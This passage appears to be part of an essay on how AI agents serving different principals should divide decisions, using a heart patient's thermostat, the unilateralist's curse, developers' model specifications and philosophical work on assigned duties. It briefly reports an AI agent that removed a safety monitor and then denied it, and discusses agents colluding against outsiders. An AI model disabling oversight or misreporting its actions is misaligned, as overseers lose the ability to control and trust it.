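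The last option is a neutral arbiter, either a person or a third agent. An arbiter can weigh the two concerns and may find a compromise, such as heating only the bedroom to 21. This takes time, and the arbiter has to learn the facts largely from the two agents, each of which is arguing for its own side. Arbiters are most useful for decisions that fall in both agents' areas, but one of the other rules has to set the flat's temperature until the arbiter decides.

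Ruth is an obvious candidate for the job because the decision affects her heart and her home, though she isn't neutral. But she can't fairly decide alone how much of her neighbours' budget to spend. A sensible arrangement might be for the association and the clinic to agree on a spending limit for her flat, for Ruth to choose a temperature within it, and for the health agent to set the thermostat when she expresses no preference.

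Nobody seems to have compared these four rules in an experiment with agents that serve different people. Outside coding, the closest evidence is *Worse Together*, in which agents with different users competed for a computing budget and did better with a lead that had no jobs of its own. This result lends some support to using an arbiter, but the experiment did not test vetoes or a fixed order of priority.

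### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is more dangerous among many agents that can each act alone than between two, which will soon notice that they disagree. Suppose that twenty agents, including those of Ruth's pharmacy, her alarm company and her son, can each shut off her boiler if they suspect a gas leak. On a freezing night with no leak, shutting it off does only harm. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that all twenty leave the boiler on is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one shuts it off is therefore about 64%.

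Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful act can go ahead even if every agent cares only about the common good. When any agent can act alone, the one that judges the act most favourably decides for everyone. If the act is harmful, that agent's judgement is the most mistaken. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

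The table shows how often someone shuts off the boiler needlessly under three rules. In the middle column, something about the situation fools all twenty agents at once 4% of the time, and their other mistakes are independent. Each agent is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| Who can shut off the boiler | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the twenty agents | 64% | 22% | 5% |
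| One assigned agent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A majority of the twenty | Less than one in a billion | 4% | 5% |

Assigning the decision to one agent reduces the risk to 5%, however many others have access. The assigned agent does not need to be wiser than the rest, because the improvement comes entirely from keeping the other nineteen out of the decision. A vote can reduce the risk further when errors are independent. With just three voters, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time.

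Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If they reason alike and see the same sensor readings, a misleading reading will lead them all to the same mistake. This weakens the curse, because the extra agents add fewer new chances of a mistake, but it also removes most of the benefit of voting. Real copies often see different inputs and have some randomness in their output, so their errors are probably only partly correlated. Even so, a unanimous vote by twenty copies may be only slightly more reliable than one copy's judgment.

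Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages agents from acting alone. Agents could follow it by discussing the decision first, by each discounting their own judgement because the most enthusiastic agent will otherwise prevail, or by deferring to the group even while they disagree with it. Assigning one agent to decide is a way of arranging that deference in advance.

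### When nobody is mistaken

If all twenty agents know there is no leak, none of them will shut off the boiler. The unilateralist's curse results from agents' errors, so it does not occur when they make none.

The clinic and the association can still disagree about the thermostat if they have different values and full knowledge would not bring them into agreement. Something like the curse then remains. If any agent can turn the heating down, the flat will be as cold as the least sympathetic principal wants. That principal understands the facts correctly but cares less about Ruth.

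In this situation there are no errors for a majority to correct, so a vote only shows which values more agents support. The association could win every vote by running more copies of its agent. To prevent this, votes would have to go to principals instead of agents, and someone would have to decide which principals get one.

Assigning one agent to set the thermostat stops the endless changes. If agents can be wrong, it also lowers the chance of a mistake from 64% to 5%. That second benefit disappears when the agents differ only in their values. The case for assigning a decider is then that the flat needs one temperature and that the principals have accepted a fair way of choosing who sets it.

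### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave towards the people they work for, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This "chain of command" resolves conflicts between instructions. If the energy agent runs on an OpenAI model, its chain of command includes the housing association but not the clinic.

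The health agent may still tell the energy agent to raise the temperature. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text that reaches a model through a tool or a quotation has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. So the energy agent should normally treat the message as information about Ruth's health, not as an order. The association could also instruct its agent to accept whatever temperature the clinic asks for, which would give the health agent jurisdiction over the temperature.

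Without such an instruction, the chain of command doesn't determine whose temperature setting applies, because it ranks the people who instruct one model, and these two agents take instructions from different people. Combining the agents would not necessarily help. In the 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank, so if one agent served the clinic and the association as equals, whichever gave the last instruction would set the thermostat. Under the same version, a model should do nothing by default if two of its most basic rules conflict, which, like a veto, is safe only when doing nothing is safe.

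OpenAI limits the harm that an agent may do to outsiders like Ruth. The new version of its Model Spec requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. Leaving a heart patient in a very cold flat would presumably count. But the new version also moved this principle from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, so the association might be able to give the permission itself, within OpenAI's firmer limits on harm.

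The new version is stricter about models overruling people. A highest-level principle requires models to support human oversight. Even a confident model must not put its own judgement above the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it, though it should raise objections through proper channels where they exist. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting round restrictions by delegating. If the association has forbidden its agent to touch the thermostat, the agent may not ask a third agent to turn the heating down.

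Anthropic takes a similar approach to orders from outsiders. Under *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from any other person or AI agent as information. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the document doesn't really cover communication between agents. That criticism seems a little strong, but two Claude agents could each treat the other's instructions as information and still not know whose temperature should stand.

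These documents describe what the developers intend, and both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a model made for clinics might need other rules. For Ruth's flat, a thermostat that accepts commands from only one agent would be safer than relying on two agents to respect a boundary.

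### Bad decisions behind a boundary

A boundary that keeps out mistaken agents also keeps out agents that are right. If the housing association ordered the heating system and gave its own agent sole control of the thermostat, the health agent could see the flat cooling to 15 degrees and only complain. The boundary would then protect a bad decision and benefit the housing association, which drew it.

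Without the boundary, however, control would pass to whichever agent changed the thermostat most often. That would not give everyone an equal say, and changing the thermostat most often is no better a qualification for control than having written the contract.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects more broadly that acting alone usually does good. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many people who defied the opinion of their time were right. But the objection is a reason to ask which acts need a boundary, and the boiler example gives a rough answer.

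Suppose there is a gas leak, and each agent has an independent 95% chance of recognising it. If any of the twenty can shut off the boiler, one of them almost certainly will, whereas a single assigned agent will miss the leak 5% of the time. Letting anyone act therefore raises the chance of the right outcome by 5 percentage points when there is a leak, and lowers it by 59 points when there isn't. If both mistakes were equally bad, anyone should be free to act only if leaks were about twelve times as common as false alarms. But missing a leak is much worse than a cold night. If it is a thousand times worse, anyone should be free to act as long as there is a real leak on at least 1.2% of the nights in question. So it makes sense to let every agent shut off the boiler when it suspects a leak, but to let only one choose the temperature.

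Defenders of boundaries can also reply that the excluded agents can still complain. The health agent can report the 15 degrees to the clinic, which can raise it with the association. Goodin's town deals with a bad lifeguard similarly, by replacing her after the rescue and not during it. A boundary also makes bad decisions easier to trace, since everyone knows which agent set the temperature. But this reply is convincing only if someone independent can change the boundary, and the objection to boundaries still holds if the association judges all complaints about its own agent.

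OpenAI is in a similar position, since it wrote the chain of command and put itself at the top. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because doing so would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to rank instructions by who gives them instead of by whether OpenAI agrees with them. It doesn't make OpenAI neutral, because the company still decides who ranks where. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new version, but the company will also decide what to do with the answers.

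Agents can also respect a boundary and still harm someone outside it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they work together when they should not. Boundaries help mainly with miscoordination and conflict. One of the paper's case studies covers collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Each algorithm sets only its own station's prices, but drivers can still end up paying more.

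Ruth's two agents could do something similar. The clinic might accept 16 degrees in her flat if the association gave it cheap office space in return. Each principal would give up only what was its own to give, and both would be satisfied. A right to refuse this deal would protect Ruth, and an agent whose principal is Ruth might too, but a clearer boundary between the two existing agents would not.

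## Exceptions, back-up duties and the limits of the argument

A health agent that cannot adjust Ruth's thermostat can at least complain to the clinic, but a swimmer in trouble whose lifeguard has fainted needs someone to act at once. If the lifeguard's special duty comes from a general duty that everyone has, the other bathers also have some responsibility for the swimmer.

Goodin says everyone else has a "residual responsibility" when nobody has the job, or when the person who has it is unwilling or unable to do it. He compares this to a hospital that admits an acutely ill patient but, through a clerical error, leaves her off every doctor's list. She is then the responsibility of all the hospital's doctors. Similarly, stateless refugees, whom no particular state has to take in, are the responsibility of all states.

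This puts the patient in much the same position as a swimmer on a beach with no lifeguard. Every doctor is responsible for her and one of them has to take her, so their first task is to put her on somebody's list. Goodin makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that bathers who want to swim without having to rescue anyone have a duty to appoint a lifeguard.

Others must also give the lifeguard what she needs. Goodin argues that since the point of assigning duties is to carry them out better, agents should get enough resources to look after the people assigned to them. The political theorist David Miller objected to putting the badly-off in charge of the badly-off and the well-off in charge of the well-off. Goodin accepts this as a criticism of existing borders but not of his model, under which those borders are also unjustified. Full knowledge would not remove the need for resources, because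 a lifeguard who knows exactly where a boat is needed must still have one.

### What Goodin took from the Genovese murder

Goodin admits that appointing one person may let everyone else off too easily. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. He suggests that the onlookers did not intervene because stopping murders was the job of the police, and that bathers might stand by in the same way while a lifeguard botches a rescue.

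When he wrote, most people believed a *New York Times* report that 38 people had watched the attack for over half an hour and that none had called the police until Genovese was dead. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found that the evidence, including the trial records, does not support this. Three witnesses at the trial had seen Genovese with her attacker, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One had scared him off by shouting. The final attack took place in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) quotes a later account that calls the original article grossly exaggerated and says two people did call the police afterwards.

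Manning and colleagues stress that this correction does not undermine the bystander experiments the story inspired. But it does remove Goodin's one real example. The AI coders who each kept to their own part of a program and left the whole unchecked are better evidence for his worry. He proposes specifying in advance who takes over when the first person fails.

### When leaving the post would do more good

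Suppose the town assigns one lifeguard, Anna, to the north end of the beach and another, Ben, to the south. If Anna knows everything, she will know when she could do more good by leaving her post. She should then leave, because her special duty gets all its force from the general duty to save lives. If she could do more good by staying, she should stay, but apparently she would have the same reason to stay without the assignment. The assignment therefore seems to make no difference to what she should do. Call this the collapse objection, because the special duty collapses into the general one.

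One reply is that other people are relying on the assignment. Suppose a swimmer gets into trouble at each end while Anna and Ben are talking in the middle of the beach. If both follow the assignment, both swimmers live. If Anna goes south, she will find Ben there and the swimmer in the north will drown. Before the town assigned the ends, she had no more reason to go north than south. Now going north saves an extra life, because Ben will go south. The objection is therefore wrong to claim that she would have had this reason without the assignment.

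On this account, the more harm Anna would do by leaving, the stronger her duty to stay. If the water is crowded and Ben is far away, someone may drown if she leaves. If it is raining and nobody is swimming, she may as well go and help someone who has fallen on the path.

Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, gives examples of why a person might stick to an earlier decision. She may have judged better when she made it, deciding again may take more effort than it is worth, or others may have relied on it. Only the third reason still applies to an agent that knows everything and reasons without effort.

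Because people rely on each other to follow an assignment, they may have reason to keep to it even when it isn't the best one. If Anna is slightly closer to the southern swimmer and Ben to the northern one, they would do better to swap ends. But if Anna swaps alone, both go south and the northern swimmer drowns. They should swap only if each can count on the other to swap too, for example because it is common knowledge that swapping is best and that both will do what is best together.

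### Raz on replacing one's own judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more ambitious reply. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer relies on what he calls exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act for certain other reasons. If the town tells Anna to guard the north end, she should set aside at least some of her reasons for going south rather than weigh them against the instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains that the excluded reasons typically include convenience and ordinary preference, so a serious emergency could still count.

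Raz doesn't think people should defer to just anyone. In a passage quoted in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021), he says the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will probably act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.

Setting aside one's own judgement works well for people whose judgement is limited. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, discusses Raz's example of an investor who has until midnight to accept a complicated deal. She is too tired and upset to trust her own judgement, so she turns it down without weighing its merits. A fully informed agent would never be in her position, so deferring to others could help it only with coordination. For example, Anna and Ben will do better by following the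 town's list than by each picking an end.

Even then, the list may matter only because of its effects. Regan argues in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”* (1990) that a coordinating directive matters because it makes one option stand out. He reports that Raz more or less concedes this by accepting that people may ignore a coordinating practice that the government tries to start but that does not catch on. If the town's list has gone unused all summer while Anna guarded the south and Ben the north, Anna should go south. The philosopher David Enoch similarly holds that what Raz calls exclusionary reasons change people's circumstances, which then trigger reasons they already had. If so, Raz's reply is much the same as the reply from reliance.

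One advantage of Raz's account is that it explains how agents can start relying on each other, which Hodgson's utilitarians had no way to do. If Anna and Ben both treat the list as settling the matter, neither has to wait for the other to form expectations. But an established habit can also let them start, so ideal agents could probably manage without exclusionary reasons. Himma goes further and argues that nobody ever needs them to decide what to do.

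The collapse objection therefore fails when leaving would upset a plan that others rely on and do more harm than good. It succeeds when nobody has relied on the assignment, or when leaving does more good than harm, including the harm to those who relied on it. Anna should leave her swimmers if they are all safe and a child is choking in the car park whom only she can help. Goodin would agree, since he holds that derived duties "cannot bar the way" to the general duties they derive from.

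### When a bather should step in

A bather who suspects that the lifeguard has failed faces the opposite decision. Let *q* be the chance that she has failed, *b* the gain from going in if she has, and *d* the damage from interfering if she hasn't. Going in brings *b* with probability *q* and does damage *d* with probability 1 − *q*. It is worth doing on average when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*d*, which means

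q > d/(b + d).

The table applies this to three ways of stepping in, with made-up figures for the damage.

| Way of stepping in | Damage compared with gain | Step in when the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Calling out to a lifeguard | One hundredth | 1% |
| Swimming out to help | Equal | 50% |
| Grabbing the controls from a pilot | Nine times as large | 90% |

It therefore makes sense to call out long before swimming out, and the lifeguard's answer will also help the bather to estimate *q*.

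Waiting can help too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lifeguard has fainted behind her sunglasses. If she hasn't, she has a 50% chance of moving in any five-second period. After ten seconds without movement, the chance that she has fainted is 17%, and after twenty it is 46%. A bather who would act once that chance reaches 50% should go in after about 21 seconds, which is a long time for someone who is drowning.

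A fully informed bather would know immediately whether she had fainted. For him, *q* is either 0 or 1, and the threshold lies between them whenever *b* and *d* are both greater than zero. He can go in at once if she has fainted, or stay out with equal confidence if she has not. Agents who know everything might undermine assignments by constantly making exceptions, but they would avoid the mistaken exceptions that make interference dangerous.

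Failure can also be a matter of degree. A lifeguard may be on her way but slow, as some members of the AI teams with preassigned tasks were. The fully informed bather then compares what will happen if he helps with what will happen if he doesn't.

### Why back-ups need an order

A bather can use the threshold to decide when to go in if he is the only person who might. If a hundred bathers know that the lifeguard has fainted, they all have the same reason to go, and they face the same problem they had before the town appointed her. If they leave it to chance, probably either nobody will go in or too many will.

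An ordered list solves this problem. The first back-up goes if the lifeguard can't, the second goes if neither of them can, and so on. If each person is independently available 95% of the time, the lifeguard and one back-up give a 99.75% chance that somebody can go, and a second back-up raises it to about 99.99%.

But a longer list of back-ups can be slower. If each back-up has to watch the previous person for 21 seconds before being sure enough to move, the second back-up won't start for 42 seconds. Fully informed back-ups avoid this delay, but they still need common knowledge of the order and of who has failed. Regan credits Raz with noticing that recognising a coordination problem is itself a second coordination problem. Both think governments can help with this, though on a beach a loud alarm would probably be enough.

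Having a back-up can also weaken the original duty. Goodin considers well-off Swedes who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't. This seems to imply that they should send all their own food to people who would otherwise starve. He avoids this conclusion by saying that people don't necessarily have to do everything themselves, and that one of their more important duties is to press their community as a whole to help.

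This answer has a practical advantage, because a welfare state could not feed every child if all parents relied on it at once. Two lifeguards, Anna and Ben, face a small version of the same problem. Either can safely leave their post if the other covers both ends, but they have to settle which of them will go.

### Taking up the slack

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller also starts from a responsibility that belongs to everyone. He argues that when several people could save a drowning bather, the duty lies with the whole group until its members have divided it fairly. They might draw straws, or divide it without speaking, as when two people each take an oar and a third pushes the boat into the water.

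Fairness matters more to Miller than to Goodin. If the others pick Darren because they are prejudiced against people like him, Miller thinks justice does not require Darren to go. Stephanie Collins objects that a crowd with no way of making decisions can't have a duty, though she accepts that its members have a duty to organise themselves. Miller replies that a duty to organise makes sense only if they already have a duty to carry out the rescue.

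The difficult cases are those in which somebody refuses to do his part. Miller imagines a lifeguard who is told that a swimmer is in trouble and says he will help after finishing his beer and sandwich. A bather swims out instead. Miller says the bather acts on a humanitarian duty, whereas the lifeguard has violated a duty of justice. The bather could therefore have forced the lifeguard to go, but the lifeguard could not have forced the bather. The bather can also claim his costs from the lifeguard. Similarly, if five people should each save one of five victims and four walk away, the fifth may have a humanitarian duty to save more than one, but the victims he leaves behind can't complain that he has wronged them.

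Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* for a stronger obligation, under which people who have done their part must take up at least some of the slack, but leaves open how much. In Finley's view, if the remaining rescuer could have saved another child without unreasonable risk and didn't, he wrongs that child. People who shirk wrong both the victims and the rescuers who have to do more as a result.

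L. J. Cohen feared that a duty to cover for others would encourage shirking, because people would know that someone else had to do their share. Finley answers that "expect" has two meanings. I may *predict* that you will do my share, but everyone can still *require* me to do it. The distinction also matters for coordination. If Anna and Ben each stay on the sand because they predict that the other will go, an assignment determines which of them is required to go.

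Another of Finley's examples resembles the story of Whiff and Poof. Two people each hold one ingredient of an antidote, which works only if the patient gets both. If neither gives up an ingredient, each can truthfully say that giving up his own would not have helped. Finley holds both responsible because neither was willing to do his part. Regan's co-operative utilitarians avoid this outcome because they start out ready to do their part in the best joint plan.

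The dispute over taking up slack mostly disappears for common-interest agents, because they don't shirk and don't mind doing more than their share if it produces the best result. Miller also limits his argument about the four who walk away to people who choose not to help, rather than people who can't. If the lifeguard has fainted instead of stopping for lunch, that argument gives no reason to think the bathers owe the swimmer any less.

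### Having a task and favouring a person

Anna is assigned the north end of the beach for the sake of coordination, which gives her no reason to care more about the people who swim there. Suppose Ben has fainted, there are no back-ups, and a swimmer is in trouble at each end. Anna can reach only one of them in time. If Ben were working, she should go north, because he would go south. Because Ben can't help, nobody will save the swimmer she leaves, and no one else's plans depend on her choice. She could go north because it is her end, but she could just as well toss a coin. If two people were drowning in the south and she could save both, she should go there.

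A mother would choose differently if her son were the swimmer in the north. She would want to save him even if the town had never assigned any responsibilities, so her reason can't come from coordination. Miller makes a similar distinction. A rescuer who can save only one of two people satisfies the duty of rescue by saving either. Friendship, family or, in Miller's view, shared nationality may give the rescuer a reason to prefer one of them, but that reason is not part of the duty.

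Goodin allows personal ties to influence how a community assigns its duties. If people enjoy helping members of their own group, it may be sensible to make them responsible for one another, but only because they will then do the job better.

An assignment can still justify acting as though some people mattered more. A defence lawyer does everything she can for her client and leaves the other side's case to the other side's lawyer. Goodin accepts this one-sidedness only if everyone has a lawyer. If the other side has none, a lawyer who favours her client only because of the division of labour has a reason to hold back, which a lawyer who thought her client really mattered more would not see.
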